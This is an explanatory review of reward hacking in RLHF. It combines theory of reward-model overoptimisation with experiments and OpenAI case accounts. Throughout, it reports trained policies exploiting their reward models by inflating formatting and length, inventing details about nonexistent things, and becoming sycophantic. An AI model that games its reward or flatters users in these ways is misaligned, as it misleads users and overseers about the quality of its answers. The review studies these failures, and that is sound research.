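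Quality improves throughout. The policy gets worse because the harm from extra length grows with the square of the shift, while the benefit from quality grows only in proportion to it. If the true reward were q alone, or q − 0.2s, it would never fall, because both are linear and positively aligned with the proxy. If it were q − 0.5s, it would fall from the start. With Gaussian features and linear rewards, the true reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant.

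The reversal is hard to predict from the reference policy's answers. Very short answers are as common as very long ones there, so s² has no correlation with s, and the proxy and true reward have a correlation of about 0.30. As the policy writes longer answers, most of the remaining variation in length is between long answers and even longer ones, so s² rises with s. The covariance between the two rewards under the current policy is 0.3 − 0.324/β, which becomes negative just as the true reward peaks.

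Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the example, hacking occurs when β is below 0.54, although further optimisation already reduces the true reward once β is below 1.08. They found such breakdowns in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, as well as in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly like human drivers, but the correlation disappeared once reinforcement learning had optimised for speed.

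In this example, we can therefore use the reward model's weights and the covariance of the features to predict how optimisation changes the features. To predict whether those changes do harm, we also need to know how people would judge answers unlike those the reference policy usually produces.

### Rare answers with high scores

Real scores are not normally distributed, and a few unusual answers can determine the effect of strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of drift reverses. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. Of the answers that correct the mistake, 99% score 0, and the remaining 1% are excellent and score 5. The answers that agree then have a much higher average score (1) than the answers that correct the mistake (0.05).

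| β | m₁/m₀ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.48 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 3% |

Weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic, as the average gap predicts, but strong optimisation nearly eliminates sycophancy because it favours the rare excellent corrections. If the rare high scores belong to flattery instead, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy. An average gap or a regression coefficient therefore reliably predicts behaviour only while the policy stays close to the reference.

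Optimisation can make a reward model's rare errors common, even if its average error is small. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the reward model score it 10 points too high, and the reward model correctly scores every other answer at 0. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but the faulty answers make up 1.5% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 2, 69% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.5. Best-of-n is much less vulnerable because it cannot raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of n. Even at n = 256, it returns a faulty answer only 2.5% of the time. When a reward model's errors have heavy tails, rare answers like these can undo the benefits of optimisation entirely.

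*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in a setting where the true reward depends on a single feature, a hidden direction in Gaussian data. A two-layer neural reward model has to find that direction and then fit the reward along it. The paper measures the true reward that the resulting policy earns rather than the model's average error on the reference distribution, because exponential weighting can magnify small errors where scores are high.

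Their upper bound on the loss in true reward has one part that depends on the choice of β and another that depends on how well the network has learned. Lowering β towards the value for the desired policy reduces the first part but magnifies the second. The more favourable of their two training methods gives extra weight to examples with high rewards. With this method and a true reward that is quadratic near its maximum, the term for limited data is proportional to β^(−1.375) and inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, leaving aside a factor for how well the training examples cover the optimised policy's answers. Keeping this term constant when β is halved therefore takes about 45 times as many examples. The factor of 45 should not be applied to real training, because the actual loss may be far below the bound and a language model is not a two-layer network. But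 the bound gives a reason to choose β according to how accurate the reward model is on the answers that optimisation favours.

### Near ties and limited data

Very strong optimisation is also sensitive to tiny weights. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common in the reference policy, but one scores 0.01 points higher because of its formatting. At β = 1, the policy chooses the two almost equally often. At β = 0.001, it chooses the better-formatted one about 22,000 times as often, and lowering that answer's score by 0.02 points would reverse the ratio. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that without regularisation, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the best policy change abruptly when several actions tie for the highest value. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. The KL penalty has a similar effect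 in the formula for π_β. If no score changes by more than δ, the log-odds between two answers change by at most 2δ/β.

Open-ended prompts usually have many answers of nearly equal quality, so even a negligible weight on formatting in the reward model can produce a policy with very uniform formatting. This doesn't necessarily make the answers worse, and developers can use the effect deliberately. Xu points out that a small penalty for wordiness can decide between equally correct answers without competing with correctness.

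The linear model also assumes that the proxy stays informative about every answer, however far the policy moves. Aouad and colleagues show how limited preference data rule this out in a model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons, of which a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

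Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly, because doubling the ceiling requires 1 + 2pM to grow to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

To test the prediction, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold reward reached under optimisation. Best-of-n and direct reweighting by exp(r/β) gave almost the same pattern. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak under best-of-n and 99.1% under reweighting, while log M explained 99.0% and 98.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the peak grows slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

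Assuming independent rewards makes the theoretical limit stricter than it would be for a reward model that generalises. If a reward model learns from a few comparisons that correct answers are better, it can apply this to answers that nobody compared. The linear model is the opposite extreme, because its features transfer perfectly to every answer.

### Imperfect optimisers

The formula for π_β describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three methods on a safety task and a summarisation task and compared the results with the theoretical limit. Best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence, but PPO and GRPO (another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short.

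An imperfect optimiser may exploit a reward model less than the formula predicts, because training may never discover a rare answer with an inflated score. It can also change the policy in ways that add KL divergence without increasing the reward. A feature becoming more common during PPO therefore doesn't show that the reward model favours it. A better test is to compare the change with the feature's covariance with the score, or to repeat the training with a reward model that gives the feature a different weight.

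## Do trained policies exploit what their reward model overvalues?

Trained policies usually exploit what their reward model overvalues. In controlled experiments, policies drifted towards the features that their own reward model favoured, and these features differed between reward models. Some overvalued features stayed rare, either because the policy hardly ever produced them to begin with or because they tended to occur in worse answers. OpenAI has described two similar cases in ChatGPT, but they are weaker evidence because it reported no training run in which only the reward changed.

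### Two equally accurate reward models

Wang, Du and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same policies against different reward models. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the same conversations and built a reward model from each. They trained each policy against each reward model, with three runs per pairing. They used a third family, OLMo 2, only in the best-of-n tests.

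Both reward models were trained on preference labels from the gold reward rather than from biased raters, so any mismatch with the gold reward came from limited data or from the networks themselves. The Qwen reward model was more accurate when given equal data, so the researchers trained it on only 3,000 pairs and the Llama reward model on 20,000. Both then picked the better answer in 79.8% of held-out pairs. Differences between the resulting policies therefore can't be due to one reward model being more accurate overall, though they could reflect the amount of training data as well as the base model.

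To measure exploitation, the researchers put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated

unmatched share = 1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward).

Wang, Du and colleagues call the proxy score minus the gold score "rent", after the economic term for income that a firm gains without producing anything of value. Their capture index is the share of the rise in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match. If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 40%. A value above 100% means that the gold reward has fallen.

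| Policy | Reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

When a policy is optimised against any imperfect proxy, part of the proxy's gain is not matched by a gain in the gold reward. In the linear Gaussian model, if both rewards have the same spread, the gold reward rises by the proxy's rise times the correlation between them. The correlation here was about 0.71, so roughly 29% of the proxy's gain should be unmatched at any strength of optimisation. With best-of-n, the unmatched share stayed fairly close to that figure. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point (112 to 261 nats), and the unmatched share grew during training. In one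 run with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. A linear model with constant weights cannot produce such growth.

The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then levelled off. Across all four pairings, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. These policies barely meet the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall. They do meet the wider definition, because late in training the proxy reward kept rising with almost no gain in gold reward. Separate judge models still preferred the final Qwen policies to their starting point in 67% of comparisons.

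Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In single runs with other penalties, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations at β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. Better reward models also left less to exploit. With best-of-64, the average unmatched share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000.

The reward models also scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies gained no extra advantage from training against a related reward model. The theory predicts this, because a bonus shared by all of a policy's answers doesn't change how they compare.

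### Formatting and length

To find out what had earned the unmatched reward, the researchers used fixed rules to delete one feature at a time, such as formatting or lists of external resources, from the finished answers. They left the rest of the text unchanged and scored the answers again. To measure the effect of length, they compared answers to the same prompt from different training runs. The table shows how much of the growth in unmatched reward each feature accounted for.

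| Policy | Reward model | Formatting | All eight deletions | Length | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 30% | 22% | 420 |
| Llama | Qwen | 8% | 12% | 14% | 308 |
| Qwen | Llama | at most 4% | 6% | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Llama | at most 4% | 9% | 22% | 553 |

(The total for the first pairing is below 35% probably because the gold reward valued some of the deleted text, such as concluding summaries, more than the proxy did.)

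The Qwen policy gained much of its unmatched reward from formatting under the Qwen reward model and almost none under the other. The policy mattered too, because the Llama policy gained far less from formatting under the same Qwen reward model. The Qwen policy developed this habit while training against the Qwen reward model. At step 100, formatting's share of the unmatched reward was −20%, meaning that formatting raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward. Perhaps the first few headings helped readers and later ones did not. Best-of-n, which can only choose among the starting policy's answers, gained no unmatched reward from formatting.

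Length followed a similar pattern. All the answers averaged about 220 tokens at the start, and on the starting policies' answers the proxy and gold rewards changed with length at almost the same rate, so a test for length bias at that point would have found little wrong. On answers from the training runs, doubling the length was associated with a proxy score 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations higher. The gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies. These estimates are correlational and overlap with those for formatting, so the shares in the table should not be added together.

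### Invented details and unanswered questions

The trained policies also differed in how they handled facts. Wang, Du and colleagues asked them 300 factual questions, with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user, and roughly 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented law. The last column shows how much suggesting a wrong answer raised the share of replies that gave it, counting only replies that gave either the correct answer or the suggested one.

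| Policy | Correct answers | No answer | Invented details | Rise in adopting the user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
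| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% | 60 points |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model answered nearly everything and almost always invented details about things that don't exist. Those trained on the Llama reward model usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The second change was much larger, because both policies already invented details in most cases before training. An average can hide a change this large. The Llama policy's gold reward had only levelled off, yet the policy now answered just 2% of ordinary factual questions correctly.

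The reward models' weights on the starting policies' answers predicted the habit of inventing details but not the habit of avoiding the question. On those answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest admissions of uncertainty, so it rewarded invention from the start. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's answers and scored invention 0.56 higher on the Llama policy's, yet training against it made invention much rarer. Only on the trained Qwen policies' answers did it score invented details clearly lower than avoiding the question, by 0.47 to 0.59. Explanations of how to look something up may have been too rare at the start for the comparison to capture their value. The training prompts also contained few questions of this kind, so the policies probably carried over habits that had earned reward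 on other questions.

Sycophancy hardly changed. The reward models gave replies roughly the same score whether or not they adopted the user's mistake, while the gold reward strongly penalised adopting it (see the first section). Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that policies learn to produce more of what the reward model favours and keep the faults it doesn't penalise. The result for sycophancy fits this, but it could also be explained by how few training prompts contained a user's mistake. The figure for the Llama policy trained on a Llama reward model is very uncertain, because few of its replies gave either answer.

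Another experiment added random checks for the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. In 2%, 5% or 20% of cases, the gold reward replaced the proxy reward and the policy was penalized for a large excess. Penalties were larger when checks were rarer, so the expected penalty for a given excess was the same. The unmatched share fell from 41% to 20%, 21% and 11%, respectively. Judge models preferred the trained policy to its starting point 67.2%, 70.9% and 71.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without checks. Frequent small penalties therefore worked better than rare large ones.

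### How much the gold reward can show

The gold reward comes from two Skywork V2 reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork V2 models of the same families and size often penalised correct answers for expressing doubt. A policy that learned to sound more certain could therefore raise both the proxy and gold rewards, and this would count as real improvement in the experiment. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, uses one of the two gold models as a training reward but adds a length penalty, which suggests that its developers didn't fully trust how the model scores length.

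Judge models from other families provide a partial check on the gold reward. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it on 87% of the pairs where the judge reached a decision, or about 79% when undecided pairs count as half agreement. The gold reward is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong on average, but the judges may share some of its biases. The gap between the two Qwen policies on invented details is a more reliable finding, because it depends on labels for what the policies wrote rather than on the gold reward.

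It is also unclear how far results from models with one to two billion parameters apply to larger ones. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of public models with seven to eight billion parameters: Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the end of preference training, the share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively. It then stayed flat in the last stage, which used rewards that a program can check. The timing suggests that preference training caused the increase, but all three series used DPO, which has no separate reward model. People also often like lists, so the increase alone doesn't show that preference training overvalued formatting.

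In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against reward models based on human preferences and measured quality with outside benchmarks. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named the online forum where the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

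### Inferring what a policy exploited

Baldo and colleagues used another language model to find these habits during training, so they did not have to guess them in advance. Every five training steps, it read 32 of the policy's answers, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt, and suggested undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. It found 20 in the counselling task. At the end of training on the reward model alone, more than 90% of answers showed at least one of these behaviours, and the average answer showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start.

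Some of these behaviours may not raise the score themselves, but only occur alongside something else that does. Nobody tested this by editing the answers, the way He and colleagues edited their explanations. The counselling list is therefore a better description of how the policy changed than of the reward model.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward using only answers from before and after training. This is possible because the formula for the optimal policy implies that, for a given prompt, the answers whose probability rose by the largest factor had the highest rewards. The researchers trained a network to pick out the trained policy's answer when it was shown alongside four from the original policy. The network's score serves as the reconstructed reward, up to a constant for each prompt and a scale factor shared by all prompts.

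In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed and actual scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructions won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies. A sparse autoencoder then split the reconstructed reward into features. For a policy with a length bias, 22 features contributed unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking. They covered verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

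This approach helps when the original reward model is unavailable, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the specific hacking. It also cannot fully separate the features that the original model rewarded from those that changed along with them. If a reward model rewards only headings and the policy's answers get longer as a result, length helps to identify the trained policy's answers, so the reconstruction may reward length too. Separating the two requires changing the reward and repeating the training.

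### Changing one weight at a time

The Qwen and Llama reward models in the first experiment differ in many ways, so comparing them shows that the choice of reward model matters but can't show which weight caused which habit. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the same Qwen policies by changing the weights on four features: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources.

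They made the changes by retraining the reward model on pairs of an answer and the same answer with one feature deleted. If the original reward model scored the full answer Δ points higher, they set its target probability of winning to σ(Δ + δ). For example, with Δ = 0.5 and δ = 4, the target rises from 62% to 99%, which trains the new model to score the feature higher. A negative δ trains it to score the feature lower. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with δ = 0, so any side effects of retraining would appear there too.

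The researchers trained six starting policies against eight edited reward models and the placebo, making 54 runs of 200 steps. Before any run, they used each feature's covariance with the change in score, among answers to the same prompt, to predict how that feature would change, which is a practical test of the covariance theorem. They excluded two edited reward models under a rule set in advance, because the answers had become extremely long. For the other six reward models, 20 changes had the same predicted direction across all six policies, and all 20 predictions were correct. The predictions also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length.

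Forecasts based on the causal effect of deleting each feature explained only 50% of the change. Almost all of the difference between the two forecasts came from length, where the causal forecast explained 7% of the change and the covariance forecast 84%. No edit rewarded length directly, but answers with more headings also tend to be longer. This confirms in real training runs that a policy can drift towards a feature because it tends to occur with rewarded ones.

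The covariance forecast also worked with each of three existing, better reward models in place of the original. For the seven changes where the forecast was consistent, it predicted every direction and 66% of their size. But the policies moved only about a quarter as far as 1/β would imply, and their early speed didn't depend on β. The optimal-policy formula therefore predicts the direction of drift better than its size after a fixed number of steps.

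Quality was harder to forecast than individual features. After 20 to 30 steps, the predicted ranking of the six edits by their effect on unmatched reward had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By the end of the runs, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, even though the forecasts for individual features still held. A team that judged these edits after a short trial would have ranked them in roughly the reverse of their final order.

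### Overvalued features that stay rare

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a language-model judge's scores. Answers earned a bonus of 0.5 for having one of four features: particular words, self-praise, a blessing or a fixed format. The researchers tested each bias on instruction following and health questions. A four-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format for health questions. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

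This fits the covariance formula, under which a bonus has little effect on a rare feature. A bonus of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the covariance between the feature and the reward when half of the answers have the feature, but only 0.005 when 1% do. The feature's covariance with the rest of the reward adds to this or offsets it. In the six successful cases, exploitation began as early as step 68 when the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers, and as late as step 478 when its odds were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones.

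*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found a similar pattern with judges that accept some empty or meaningless answers as correct. For each type of flawed answer, the researchers multiplied how often the policy already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In their main experiments, the type with the highest product was the first one exploited in all 12 runs with exploitation, while the acceptance rate alone predicted the first type in only six. When they blocked one type by rule, the product predicted the first one exploited in three of four runs. They had to teach the policy to give these answers beforehand, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the flaws.

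A policy may pick up a preference from its reward model only in weakened form. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in a reward model, and only 17% to 23% of its strength appeared in the trained policy. But a small part of the reward can be enough to pass on a preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two judges with different preferences and split the reward into the average of their scores and the difference between them. The difference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, yet removing it stopped the preference from passing to the policy in both settings tested.

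### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to overuse the word "goblin". Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, so the concentration alone doesn't show that the reward caused the overuse.

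OpenAI then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning for the same task, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. This is good evidence that the words were associated with higher reward, which is the only condition the covariance theorem requires. The words themselves may not have caused the higher reward, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

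The signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The covariance formula treats each prompt separately, so it cannot explain this spread. But the policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit learned on some prompts can carry over to others. OpenAI adds that developers reused some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It has since both removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, so a later decline in goblins would not show how much the reward alone had contributed.

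There is less evidence of such exploitation in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that several changes may have contributed together, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

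This could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 2. If user ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, flattery lowers it by 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, but a developer who checked only the primary signal would see no difference.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report how strongly the ratings favoured flattery or what happened when it trained without them. It also says that users' saved memories sometimes made the problem worse, a factor unrelated to the reward. The account is therefore evidence that a reward signal contributed, but not that it was the main cause.

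The case also shows why an independent measure of quality matters. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on trials with a small number of users, which had gone well. Those trials included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so they were likely to favour the same flattery.

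## Which Goodhart failures can uneven sensitivity explain?

Mistaken feature weights can explain why a policy's score rises by more than its quality, and often why its quality eventually falls. They do not explain failures caused by very rare, extreme scoring errors or by a system interfering with its own score. Some deviations from the true reward even speed up training, so the more accurate of two reward models is not always the better one to train on.

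### Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways optimising a proxy can fail into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these categories to reward models.

Regressional failure occurs when the proxy equals the true reward plus an unrelated error. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then also selects for the error. If both parts have a normal distribution, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

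Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

Suppose the true reward is quality q and the reward model scores q + 0.5s, where s is length and the two features are independent with variance 1. The error is 0.5s, with variance 0.25, so 80% of the gain in score is real. A mistaken weight on length is enough to produce regressional failure, but it isn't necessary. Errors may also be scattered across answers without following any feature a researcher could name, in which case a regression would find the right weights and leave the errors in its residual. Under these assumptions, the true reward never falls, but it rises by less than the score does.

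In extremal failure, optimisation pushes answers into a region where the relationship seen in training no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to prefer length, and the policy then writes answers so long that further words add nothing. The weight on length was correct for the training data, so measuring it there would not have revealed a problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate.

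Causal failure occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of information, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. The earlier reward model with a noisy measurement of quality has this flaw. Choosing the answers it scores highest from the reference policy's output produces the predicted gain on average, but adding the spurious feature alone does not. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore distinguish selecting among existing cases from intervening to change them. Reinforcement learning is more prone to causal failure than best-of-n because it can change a habit across all of a policy's answers, while best-of-n only selects among existing ones.

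In adversarial failure, an agent exploits the metric to pursue its own goals. A reward model's weights may determine which weakness the agent exploits, but the failure comes from the agent's goals. Gao and colleagues did not expect this failure in their experiments because they considered their GPT-3 models too weak for adversarial strategies. Manheim and Garrabrant also include a version in which the incentive creates the motive, which they call the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. Ordinary reward hacking resembles this version, with the weight on a feature serving as the bounty.

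### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of these failures come from Gao and colleagues, who used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

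best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). If a better reward model halved β and left α unchanged, the peak would be twice as high and would occur at four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

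Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional failure and β mainly to extremal failure. They argue that a normally distributed or tightly bounded error can slow the rise of the gold reward but cannot reverse it, so something else must cause the fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness outside the training data. Their interpretation of the curves is reasonable, but they did not identify which features the policies exploited, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from mistaken weights.

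Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier without improving it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. This fits the levelling-off that Wang, Du and colleagues saw in their penalised runs, although Gao and colleagues warn that their own result may depend heavily on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. But correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline in the gold measure and may have made it worse, so excessive weight on length was not the only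 cause.

### Any mismatch in weights allows reward hacking

A more basic question is whether a proxy can be imperfect and still safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's average reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no increase in the proxy can ever reduce the true reward.

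Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any improvement in the proxy adds at least one point and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

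The first proxy is safe only if the robot can't choose at random. If it can, it could clean the attic half of the time and do nothing the other half, which earns 0.5 points on average under both rewards. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so the pair of rewards is then hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. Language models are stochastic policies, so the stricter result applies to them.

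When reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of its average features. If the proxy's weights are mistaken and the policy can move these averages in any direction, some change raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. For example, suppose the proxy's weights on quality and clarity are 3 and 1, and the true weights are 2 and 1. Raising average quality by 1 and lowering average clarity by 2.5 increases the proxy reward by 0.5 and reduces the true reward by 0.5.

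A proxy can be hackable even if optimising it does not lower the true reward. In the linear Gaussian model, a proxy with mistaken weights is hackable, but optimising it keeps raising the true reward as long as the two rewards are positively correlated. Some policy changes would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but optimisation does not make them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit.

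### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when the path an optimiser takes becomes harmful. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every reward is a linear function on it. An optimiser that always climbs in the steepest direction moves in a straight line through the interior until it hits a face, then turns and continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

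If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward rises along the first segment. After a turn it may fall, because the component of the proxy along the face may point away from the true reward, even if the two rewards agree well overall.

For a single prompt, the coordinates are the probabilities of the answers, and the faces are where a probability is zero. Suppose a policy chooses among a polished answer with an error, a plain correct answer and an irrelevant one. The reward model scores them 10, 9 and 0, and their true values are 7, 10 and 0.

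| Stage | Polished, with error | Plain, correct | Irrelevant | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Irrelevant answer eliminated | 53% | 47% | 0% | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 7 |

At first, most of the improvement comes from dropping the irrelevant answer, which raises both rewards. Once it is gone, the only way to raise the reward model's score is to replace correct answers with polished ones. Along this last segment, the true reward falls as the score rises, even though the angle between the two rewards is only 22°. The KL-penalised optimum from the earlier formula behaves much the same way. As β falls, its true reward rises to about 8.1 near β = 2.4 and then falls towards 7.

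The linear Gaussian model never shows this reversal because its features can increase without limit, so it has no faces. The example requires only a mistaken preference for polish and a limited supply of obviously bad answers to eliminate. Unlike the earlier example with quality and length, it doesn't require a curved reward.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations of small tasks, such as finding a way across a grid, and true reward dropped in 19.3% of them. Drops were less common when the angle was small. The rate depends on how they generated the tasks and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often true reward would drop with language models.

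They also derive a rule for when to stop optimising. If the angle is at most θ, optimisation should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (after subtracting its mean, in the example). For θ = 22°, the threshold in the example is about 2.9. The gain is 7.8 on the first segment and 0.7 on the second, so the rule stops optimisation at the end of the first segment, which is the best point. But a developer who believed that the angle was at most 5° would set the threshold at 0.68, continue through the second segment, and end with a true reward of 7.

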